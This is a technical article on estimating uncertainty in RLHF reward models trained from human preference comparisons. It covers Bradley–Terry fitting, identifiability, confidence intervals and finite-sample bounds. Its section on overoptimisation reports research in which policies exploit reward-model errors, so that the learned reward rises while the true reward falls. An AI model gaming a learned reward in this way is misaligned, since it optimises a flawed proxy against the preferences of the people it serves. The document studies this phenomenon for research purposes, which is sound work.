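# Uncertainty quantification for reward models trained from human preference comparisons

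## What preference comparisons reveal about rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers usually build one from a language model and fit it to preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt a person chose. They then train another language model, the policy, to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The comparisons are limited in number and people's choices are partly random, so the fitted scores contain error. Uncertainty quantification means estimating the size of that error, typically as an interval around a score or around the difference between two scores.

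In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 to infer an objective from qualitative judgements. They explain that developers often learn the reward before training the policy because they can use ordinary supervised learning to fit the reward model and can evaluate that model separately. Developers can therefore compute and test an interval for the reward before any policy has trained on the scores.

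### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the pipeline that became standard. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to get a starting model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, and the developers found that shuffling them together as separate data points made the reward model overfit. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

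In the last step the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. A KL penalty holds the policy near the starting model. Writing $\hat r$ for the learned reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

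The KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the starting model gave it. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known solution of this problem:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

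Training multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. An error in $\hat r$ for a response therefore multiplies that response's probability, before rescaling, by an exponential of the error.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards:

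$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability.

| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the first response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Negative gaps mirror these values, so a gap of −1 gives 27%. The curve flattens quickly, so it takes many votes to distinguish a gap of 3, which gives a 95% preference, from a gap of 5, which gives 99.3%.

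Fitting the reward model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y_i^+$ for the response the person chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the other, the log-likelihood of $n$ independent comparisons is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Suppose the model gives response A a reward one unit above response B. If the person chose A, the comparison adds log 0.73, or about −0.31, to the log-likelihood. If the person chose B, it adds log 0.27, or about −1.31. Training adjusts the rewards to bring the total as close to zero as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is logistic regression on the features of one response minus those of the other.

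The model also sets the unit of reward. The gap between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the higher-reward one, so a gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Some versions, such as the one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), first divide the gap by a noise scale. Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale then leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether people have strong preferences or just choose consistently. Researchers usually fix the noise scale at one, and intervals from two studies are comparable only if both follow this convention.

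### Why only gaps are identifiable

Take any reward function and add a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$. For any two responses to that prompt,

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged, because each term of the log-likelihood depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. This holds for any amount of data, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that people would be happier with the first answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A neural network will still output some level for every prompt, since its parameters have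 to take some value, but the comparisons provide no evidence for that level.

Losing the prompt-dependent constant is harmless for training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions differing only by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the constant multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor.

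A bound on a single response's reward has no meaning until someone chooses where zero is. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show how much this choice can change the intervals. In their survey, 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software's default set the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", to zero, although it had the fewest comparisons, only 8. Its score then had no uncertainty, and the other 20 activities all had very wide intervals. When Wu and colleagues instead required the scores to sum to zero, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others became narrow. The data and the fitted gaps between scores were identical in both analyses. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance across scores, and they recommend it.

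Reward-model developers have their own conventions for setting the zero point of the scores. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero. Both conventions apply the same shift to every prompt, so the level of each prompt's scores remains arbitrary. A stricter convention subtracts from each score the average score of several of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The "reward of a response" is then the difference between its score and that of a typical answer, so an interval around it describes a quantity that the comparisons can inform.

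Uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong if reward scores are not centred. Suppose one reward model scores a pair of responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both models put the gap at 1, but the standard deviation of their scores for either response is about 7. Treating that spread as uncertainty would suggest that the models are highly uncertain, even though they agree on the comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes centring as crucial for this reason, and as often overlooked. Its ensembles include an extra training term that pulls scores towards zero.

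Comparisons do not always determine the gaps between rewards. In the classical setting, with a fixed list of items, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gaps exists and is unique only if, however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten one in the other. If no item in one group has been compared with any in the other, the data do not constrain the gap between the groups. If they have been compared and one side always wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so no finite estimate exists. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains why this theory does not carry over directly to reward models, where a single network has to score every possible prompt and response. A new response has usually appeared in no comparison, so its score depends on features it shares with responses that have. Pukdee, Balcan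 and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that even a perfect fit to unlimited Bradley–Terry data guarantees correct probabilities only for the kinds of pairs that the data compare, so the estimated gap for any other kind of pair is an extrapolation.

Fitting a reward model to preference comparisons recovers the reward implied by people's choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the example of labellers who habitually favour concise answers or familiar formats. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, so a score may have a narrow uncertainty interval even though the same labellers would reject it on reflection.

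### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. A coin flip is uncertain because the process is random, and studying the coin further does not help. Most English speakers are unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail because they have not looked it up. For reward models, aleatoric uncertainty, or label noise, is the randomness in people's choices that would remain even if the reward function were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function itself, which more data would reduce.

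Preference labels contain a lot of noise. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and labellers chose independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of 300,000 labels changed when they were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always favouring the higher-scoring response.

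Suppose a thousand people vote on a pair of responses and split 500 to 500. A binomial calculation puts the reward gap between about −0.12 and 0.12 with 95% confidence, so we know quite precisely that it is close to zero. Now suppose a second pair is of an unfamiliar kind, such as two proofs in a branch of mathematics absent from the training data, and the gap is equally likely to be +3 or −3. If it is +3, 95% of people would choose the first proof, and if it is −3, 5% would.

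The predicted probability is 50% for both pairs. For the second pair it is the average of 95% and 5%. A standard identity, which *RewardUQ* uses, recovers the difference. Let $Y$ be 1 if the next person chooses the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the unknown true probability of that choice. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{label noise}}.$$

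The left side is 0.25 for both pairs, as it is for any 50% prediction. For the thousand-vote pair, the epistemic term is about 0.00025 and label noise makes up the rest. For the unfamiliar pair, the epistemic term is about 0.205 and label noise is only 0.045. A single predicted probability therefore determines the total but not how it divides between the two terms. Methods that treat a small predicted gap as a sign of uncertainty can't distinguish the pairs either, because both have a predicted gap of zero even though only the unfamiliar pair's gap is uncertain.

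Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the distinction may not matter to someone who must choose immediately. It does matter to someone who can wait, abstain or gather more data. Another thousand votes on the first pair would barely reduce the uncertainty, whereas a handful on the second would reduce it considerably.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues. A coin toss is not random to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, a 500–500 split may come from a thousand undecided people or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. In the second case, a model given each voter's identity could learn to predict much of the apparent noise. The plain Bradley–Terry model has one fixed reward function, so all randomness is in the choice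 and all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

### What one may want to bound

| Quantity | Meaning | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of one response | Its standing relative to a stated baseline, such as the starting model's average answer to the prompt | Whether to discard the response, or lower its score in training |
| Reward gap | The difference between two responses to one prompt | Which response to use, and whether an apparent improvement is real |
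| Preference probability | The share of people who would choose the first response | Which pairs to have labelled, and whether predictions match observed choices |
| A policy's average reward | The mean over prompts and the policy's responses, relative to the starting model | Whether to continue training, and whether to release the policy |

Combining separate intervals for two rewards can make the interval for the preference probability too wide. *RewardUQ* bounds this probability by pairing the upper reward bound for one response with the lower reward bound for the other. If the estimated rewards are equal and each has a margin of ±1, the gap between them could lie anywhere from −2 to 2, and the probability anywhere from 12% to 88%. But two responses to the same prompt often share much of their error, which cancels in the gap. If the gap is uncertain by only ±0.3, the probability lies between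 43% and 57%. Bounding the gap directly and applying the sigmoid to both bounds is therefore usually better. Even a narrow interval for the share of people who would choose a response leaves the next person's choice just as random.

When two policies answer the same prompts, prompt constants cancel in the difference between their average rewards. Independent errors on separate responses average out, but errors shared across responses do not. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers by one unit, and training moves the policy from short answers to long ones, the estimated improvement is one unit too high no matter how many responses we sample.

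### Overoptimisation

Errors in a reward model matter more because policy training searches for high-scoring responses rather than typical ones. A response can score high because it is good or because the model greatly overestimates its reward. Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how optimising against a learned reward model affects the reward it was trained to predict. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation increased, the gold reward first rose and then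 fell. For best-of-n, it followed $d(\alpha - \beta' d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta')$.

Plain random error cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed and the learned reward adds independent normal noise with the same variance. A response that scores 4 above average is then truly 2 above average, on average, so higher scores still indicate better responses. Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors have some other distribution or something besides noise contributes to the fall.

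Reward-model errors on rare responses can have a large effect on the trained policy, as the formula for $\pi^*$ shows. Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times. A set of 10,000 comparisons would contain about two examples, so an error on them would barely affect the log-likelihood or the accuracy on held-out pairs. Suppose also that the correct reward for every response is zero, but the reward model gives this rare kind a reward of 5 and scores the rest correctly. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the rare kind's share of responses to about 1.5%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, and the share rises to 69%. The KL divergence of that policy from the starting model is about 5.7 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), slightly less than the conventional figure for choosing the best of 1,000 samples.

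More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified world in which rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. They prove that no policy within a KL budget $K$, informed by $M$ comparisons, can improve on the starting policy by more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. They advise letting the KL budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit the square root of $\log M$ very well. For the smallest reward model $\log M$ itself fits almost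 equally well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slowness of the growth.

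## Computing a confidence interval for a reward gap from fixed features

A confidence interval is easiest to derive when the reward is a weighted sum of features that stay fixed during training. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of $d$ numbers describing response $y$ to prompt $x$, and suppose that $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$ for unknown weights $\theta$. Developers usually take $\phi$ from the last hidden layer of a language model, so $d$ is large. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If developers also train the lower layers, as they often do, the features change and the interval needs the extension in the next section.

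For two responses to the same prompt, the reward gap is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \theta^\top z, \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

The vector $z$ is the feature difference. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in $z$, just as prompt constants cancel in the reward gap. Fitting $\theta$ by maximum likelihood is logistic regression on feature differences, and the methods for computing its standard errors are well established.

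### The information matrix and the Wald interval

Let $z_i$ be the feature difference in training comparison $i$. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i = \sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$ be the probability of that choice. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $\sum_i (Y_i - p_i) z_i$, so each comparison pulls the weights along its own feature difference, and pulls harder the more surprising the choice was. Differentiating once more and changing the sign gives the information matrix:

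$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, z_i z_i^\top, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the fitted gap. The outer product $z_i z_i^\top$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that records the direction of $z_i$, so $H$ accumulates the directions that the data cover.

The gradient is zero at the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. Treating it as a straight line between $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ gives

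$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - p_i)\, z_i.$$

If people choose independently, the terms of the sum are independent noise with mean zero, and the covariance of the sum is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) z_i z_i^\top$, which is $H$ again. The covariance of $\hat\theta$ is therefore about $H^{-1} H H^{-1} = H^{-1}$, and the estimated gap for a new pair with feature difference $z$ has variance $z^\top H^{-1} z$. With enough comparisons the error is close to normal, which gives the 95% Wald interval:

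$$\hat\theta^\top z \;\pm\; 1.96 \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Applying the sigmoid to both ends gives an interval for the preference probability.

The weights $w_i$ strongly affect the width of the interval. Suppose we repeatedly ask people to compare the same kind of pair, which differs by one unit in a single feature, and we want to estimate the reward gap to within ±0.1.

| True gap | Weight $w$ | Comparisons needed for ±0.1 |
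|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 22,000 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 1.1 million |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a comparison is informative when its feature difference is large and its outcome is not close to certain.

The computation is small by the standards of language models. With 4,096 features, $H$ has about 17 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes in double precision. The same factorisation of $H$ can be reused for every new pair.

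### A worked example with two features

Suppose two features describe a response, its detail and its formality. The training data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail and 4 between responses that differ by one unit of formality. All the fitted gaps are small, so take every $w$ as 0.25. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 \times 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \times 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

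Now take two new pairs, each with an estimated gap of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% preference.

| New pair differs by | $z$ | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of detail | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.39 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| One unit of formality | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 ± 1.96 | 0.17 to 0.91 |

The pairs have the same point estimate, so a reward model without intervals would not distinguish them. For a pair that differs by one unit in both features, the estimated gap has variance 1/25 + 1 = 1.04, nearly all of it from formality.

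$H$ is usually not diagonal. Suppose instead that in all 104 comparisons the more detailed response was also the more formal one, so that every $z_i$ was (1, 1). The data would then determine the sum of the two weights with a standard error of about 0.2, but not how the sum divides between them. Training would still return some weight for detail, but $H$ would have no inverse, and the interval for a pair differing only in detail would be infinitely wide.

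### Bounding the gap directly

With linear features we can calculate how much combining separate intervals for two responses exaggerates the uncertainty of the gap. Keep $H = \mathrm{diag}(25, 1)$ and take responses with features (3, 2) and (2, 2). Putting each response's own features into the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{25} + 4} \approx 2.09, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{25} + 4} \approx 2.04.$$

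Both standard errors come almost entirely from error in the poorly measured weight on formality, which is multiplied by 2. Because the responses are equally formal, an error in that weight moves both rewards by the same amount and does not change the gap. The feature difference is (1, 0), so the gap's standard error is 0.2.

The direct calculation gives a reward gap of 0.4 ± 0.39. Pairing the upper bound for one response with the lower bound for the other would give 0.4 ± 8.1, and treating the two errors as independent and adding their variances would give 0.4 ± 5.7. Both intervals are too wide because the errors have a correlation of 0.996, which neither method accounts for.

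*RewardUQ* computes the width of each response's interval from that response's features alone, and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. In this example the intervals overlap almost completely, even though the direct interval for the gap, 0.01 to 0.79, just excludes zero. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, avoid this problem by defining uncertainty on the pair. Their measure is the largest difference between the gaps predicted by any two reward functions that fit the data well, so it is zero when the two responses are the same.

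An interval for a single response works the same way once we choose a baseline. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them measures only the second feature's weight, so the uncertainty of either response's raw score can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting a reference vector $v$ from the features fixes this, and the paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb. Subtracting the average features of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt would match the previous section's convention.

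The same formula also works for the difference between two policies' average rewards, where $z$ is the difference between their average feature vectors. If one policy's answers are one unit more formal on each of 1,000 prompts, the average $z$ is still (0, 1) and the margin is still ±1.96.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The example fixed both gaps at 0.4 to isolate the effect of $H$, but four votes on a one-unit difference cannot produce the estimated gap of 0.4 in the formality row. A 2–2 split gives 0, and a 3–1 split gives log 3, or about 1.1. A unanimous vote gives no finite estimate, and if the true gap is 0.4, four independent votes are unanimous about 15% of the time. With a 3–1 split, the Wald interval for the preference probability runs from 24% to 97%, which is somewhat too narrow, since an exact binomial interval runs from 19% to 99%.

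Having many features is a more serious problem, because even a large dataset can contain few comparisons per feature. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that when the number of features is a non-negligible fraction of the number of observations, the fitted weights are clearly biased and their variance is much larger than the classical formula predicts. This is often the case for reward models. The version of the UltraFeedback preference dataset that *RewardUQ* uses has about 62,000 training comparisons, which is about 15 per feature for a model with 4,096 features and 5 per feature for one with 12,288. I would not trust an unadjusted Wald interval at those ratios without testing it on held-out data.

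The derivation also assumed independent choices, which pairs split from the same ranking are not. In the extreme case, copying every comparison nine times would multiply $H$ by nine and cut every interval to a third of its width, with no new information. Zhu and colleagues show that the weights fitted to split rankings are still asymptotically normal around the truth, but with a different covariance. To estimate it, add up the terms $(Y_i - p_i) z_i$ within each ranking to get one vector $g_j$ per ranking, and replace $H^{-1}$ by

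$$H^{-1} \Big( \sum_j g_j g_j^\top \Big) H^{-1}.$$

For independent comparisons the middle matrix is close to $H$ and the formula reduces to the old one.

### A guarantee for a finite number of comparisons

The Wald interval is exact only in the limit of infinite data. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of comparisons $n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

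Here $\|v\|_A$ means $\sqrt{v^\top A v}$, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, which is long in the directions that the data barely cover. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any gap is at most the right-hand side of the inequality times $\sqrt{z^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z}$.

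The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The true reward is exactly linear in the known features.
- No feature vector is longer than $L$, and the true weights have length at most $B$ and sum to zero.
- People choose independently according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The choice of which pairs to compare does not depend on the answers.

The proof starts from the fact that the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ make the recorded choices at least as probable as the true weights $\theta^*$ do. So if the log-likelihood curves sharply, the two sets of weights cannot be far apart. Its curvature in any direction is at least $\kappa$ times the value given by $\Sigma$. The gradient at the true weights pushes $\hat\theta$ away from $\theta^*$. This gradient is a sum of independent bounded errors, so a concentration inequality limits its squared size to a multiple of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$. Dividing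 this noise by the curvature gives the first term. The term $\lambda B^2$ accounts for adding $\lambda I$.

The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all the gaps that the assumptions allow. If gaps can reach $G$ in either direction,

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}}.$$

The bound is proportional to $1/\kappa$, which is about 57 for gaps up to 4 and about 3,000 for gaps up to 8. Raising the largest allowed gap from 4 to 8 therefore makes every interval about 53 times wider, and restoring the original width would take about 2,800 times as many comparisons.

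Notation for this constant varies between papers. Zhu and colleagues write $\gamma$. Their printed lemma uses $G = LB$, but their proof allows gaps up to $2LB$, so $2LB is the safe value. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use $\kappa$ for the reciprocal, the largest inverse slope. So do Ben Yahmed and colleagues, who note that it exceeds 22,000 when rewards lie between −5 and 5. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, interpret this reciprocal as a measure of how identifiable the reward is from preferences, where a large value means that the sigmoid is flat and the reward is hard to learn.

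Some of this pessimism is justified, because large gaps are hard to measure, as the table of comparisons needed showed. Das and colleagues believe that some dependence on the flattest part of the sigmoid is unavoidable when the target is the reward itself rather than the preference probability. But the bound weights every comparison as if its gap were the largest allowed, even if most of the actual gaps are close to zero. The matrix $H$ avoids this by giving each comparison its own weight.

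In the example with detail and formality, suppose we know that the weight vector has length at most 2, so that one-unit differences produce gaps of at most 2 and $1/\kappa$ is about 9.5. The finite-sample margin at 95% is then 2.1$C$ for detail and 10.6$C$ for formality. If $C$ were 1, both intervals would be wider than the range from −2 to 2 that we assumed. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, so it describes how error changes with the amount of data and the dimension but can't be used to compute a numerical margin.

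### Coverage for one pair, for all pairs and at all times

Coverage is how often the intervals contain the true value when we repeat both the data collection and the interval construction. "95% coverage" can mean several things, and in the example the margins for these meanings differ by a factor of five.

The Wald interval with multiplier 1.96 has about 95% coverage for a single pair chosen in advance. If we check 20 pairs whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true gap is 64%. The problem is worse when we choose a pair because it includes the highest-scoring response, since searching for high scores favours overestimates.

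For a fixed list of $m$ pairs, dividing the allowed 5% error among them (the Bonferroni correction) raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.06 for a thousand pairs and 5.45 for a million. To cover every possible pair at once, we need an ellipsoid that contains the whole vector $\theta^*$. The large-sample multiplier is then the square root of the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.45 for two features and 65 for 4,096. So for a large model, listing the candidate responses first and correcting for the length of the list gives much narrower intervals, provided that nobody chose the list by looking at the reward model's errors.

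If a team recomputes a 95% interval after every batch of comparisons and stops when the interval excludes zero, the interval will eventually exclude zero even if the true gap is zero. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) constructs a confidence set for each sample size such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the sets contain the true weights. This construction also allows each comparison to depend on earlier answers, which the bound of Zhu and colleagues does not.

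The argument rests on likelihood ratios. Take any fixed candidate $\theta$ and divide the probability it gives to the recorded choices by the probability that $\theta^*$ gives them. Each new choice multiplies this ratio by a factor whose expected value is 1. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and evolves in this way has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$, a result known as Ville's inequality. The same is true of the ratio averaged over many candidates. The true weights therefore rarely fit the data much worse than the best-fitting weights do. Lee and colleagues keep every $\theta$ whose log-likelihood is within

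$$\log\frac{1}{\delta} + d \log\!\Big(\max\Big\{e,\ \frac{2eSM}{d}\Big\}\Big)$$

of the maximum. Here $S$ is a known bound on the length of the weights, feature differences have length at most 1, and $M = (1 + S/2)\,n$ limits how fast the log-likelihood can change.

Every constant in the threshold is explicit, so we can compute its value, which is 17.1 for 104 comparisons, two features and $S = 2$. If 60 of 100 people chose the more detailed response, the confidence interval for the weight on detail is about −0.8 to 1.7. Lee and colleagues also give an ellipsoid built from $H$, which is easier to use but looser. Its multiplier is $\sqrt{2(1+S) \times 17.1}$, or about 10.1.

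| What holds with 95% probability | Multiplier | Margin for detail | Margin for formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interval for one pair chosen in advance | 1.96 | ±0.39 | ±1.96 |
| The intervals for every pair, at one sample size | 2.45 | ±0.49 | ±2.45 |
| The intervals for 1,000 listed pairs, by Bonferroni | 4.06 | ±0.81 | ±4.06 |
| The intervals for every pair, at every sample size | 10.1 | ±2.0 | ±10.1 |

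Only the last row is valid without a normal approximation. Its multiplier also depends only mildly on the assumed range of rewards. Doubling $S$ from 2 to 4 raises the multiplier from 10.1 to 13.9, whereas $1/\kappa$ grows sixfold. The number of features is a bigger obstacle, since the multiplier would be about 380 with 4,096 features and 62,000 comparisons.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend sets of this kind to reward functions that need not be linear. The log-likelihood threshold is again explicit, but for reward gaps of up to 2 it is at least 180 times a logarithm, or about 900 after 104 comparisons. A reward function with gaps that small has a total loss of at most 221 on 104 comparisons, so the set excludes none of these functions. Because the threshold is explicit, users can check this before relying on the guarantee.

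In practice, most people who need a usable interval start with the Wald interval, or the Bayesian interval described next, and check it empirically. The theorems are most useful for choosing which matrix to use and predicting how the interval's width changes with more data.

### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian analysis arrives at almost the same interval by a different route. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data, usually normal with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution, which has no simple formula for logistic regression. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The result, which *RewardUQ* calls a Bayesian linear head, is

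$$\theta \mid \text{data} \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta_\lambda,\ (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\hat\theta_\lambda$ maximises the log-likelihood minus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. A 95% interval for a gap is $\hat\theta_\lambda^\top z \pm 1.96\sqrt{z^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} z}$, which is the Wald interval with $\lambda$ added to the diagonal of $H$.

In the example, setting $\lambda = 1$ changes $\mathrm{diag}(25,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(26,2)$. The margin for detail falls from 0.39 to 0.38, and the margin for formality from 1.96 to 1.39. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the margins are 0.39 and 1.87. The prior has little effect where data are plentiful. In a direction with no data, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the width of the interval comes entirely from the prior. The interval is still finite, but its width is only as credible as the choice of $\lambda$.

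The two intervals also have different coverage guarantees. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated weight on formality has a sampling standard error of only 0.5, but the penalty biases it by shrinking it halfway to zero. If the true weight is drawn from the prior, the squared bias averages 0.25. Adding the sampling variance of 0.25 gives 0.5, which equals the posterior variance. So the Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over weights drawn from the prior. For a true weight far out in the prior's tail, the bias is larger than the interval allows for, and the interval will miss the true value too often.

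Training code normally averages the loss over comparisons, while $H$ is a sum, so a penalty of $\lambda$ on the averaged loss corresponds to $n\lambda$ on the diagonal of $H$. The formulas in *RewardUQ* use the same $\lambda$ for an averaged loss and a summed $H$, so anyone who copies both should rescale $\lambda$ in one of them.

### Dropping the weights

Some implementations replace $H$ with the unweighted matrix

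$$V = \sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

Das and colleagues make this substitution in the practical version of their algorithm, which repeatedly picks the most uncertain pairs, has people label them and refits the model. The weights $w_i$ depend on the fitted gaps, so every refit changes all of them and requires recomputing $H$ from the whole dataset. Updating $V$ only requires adding the new outer products. They note that their theorem still holds, since its proof already uses the smallest slope to replace $H$ with a multiple of the unweighted matrix. *RewardUQ* follows them in dropping the weights.

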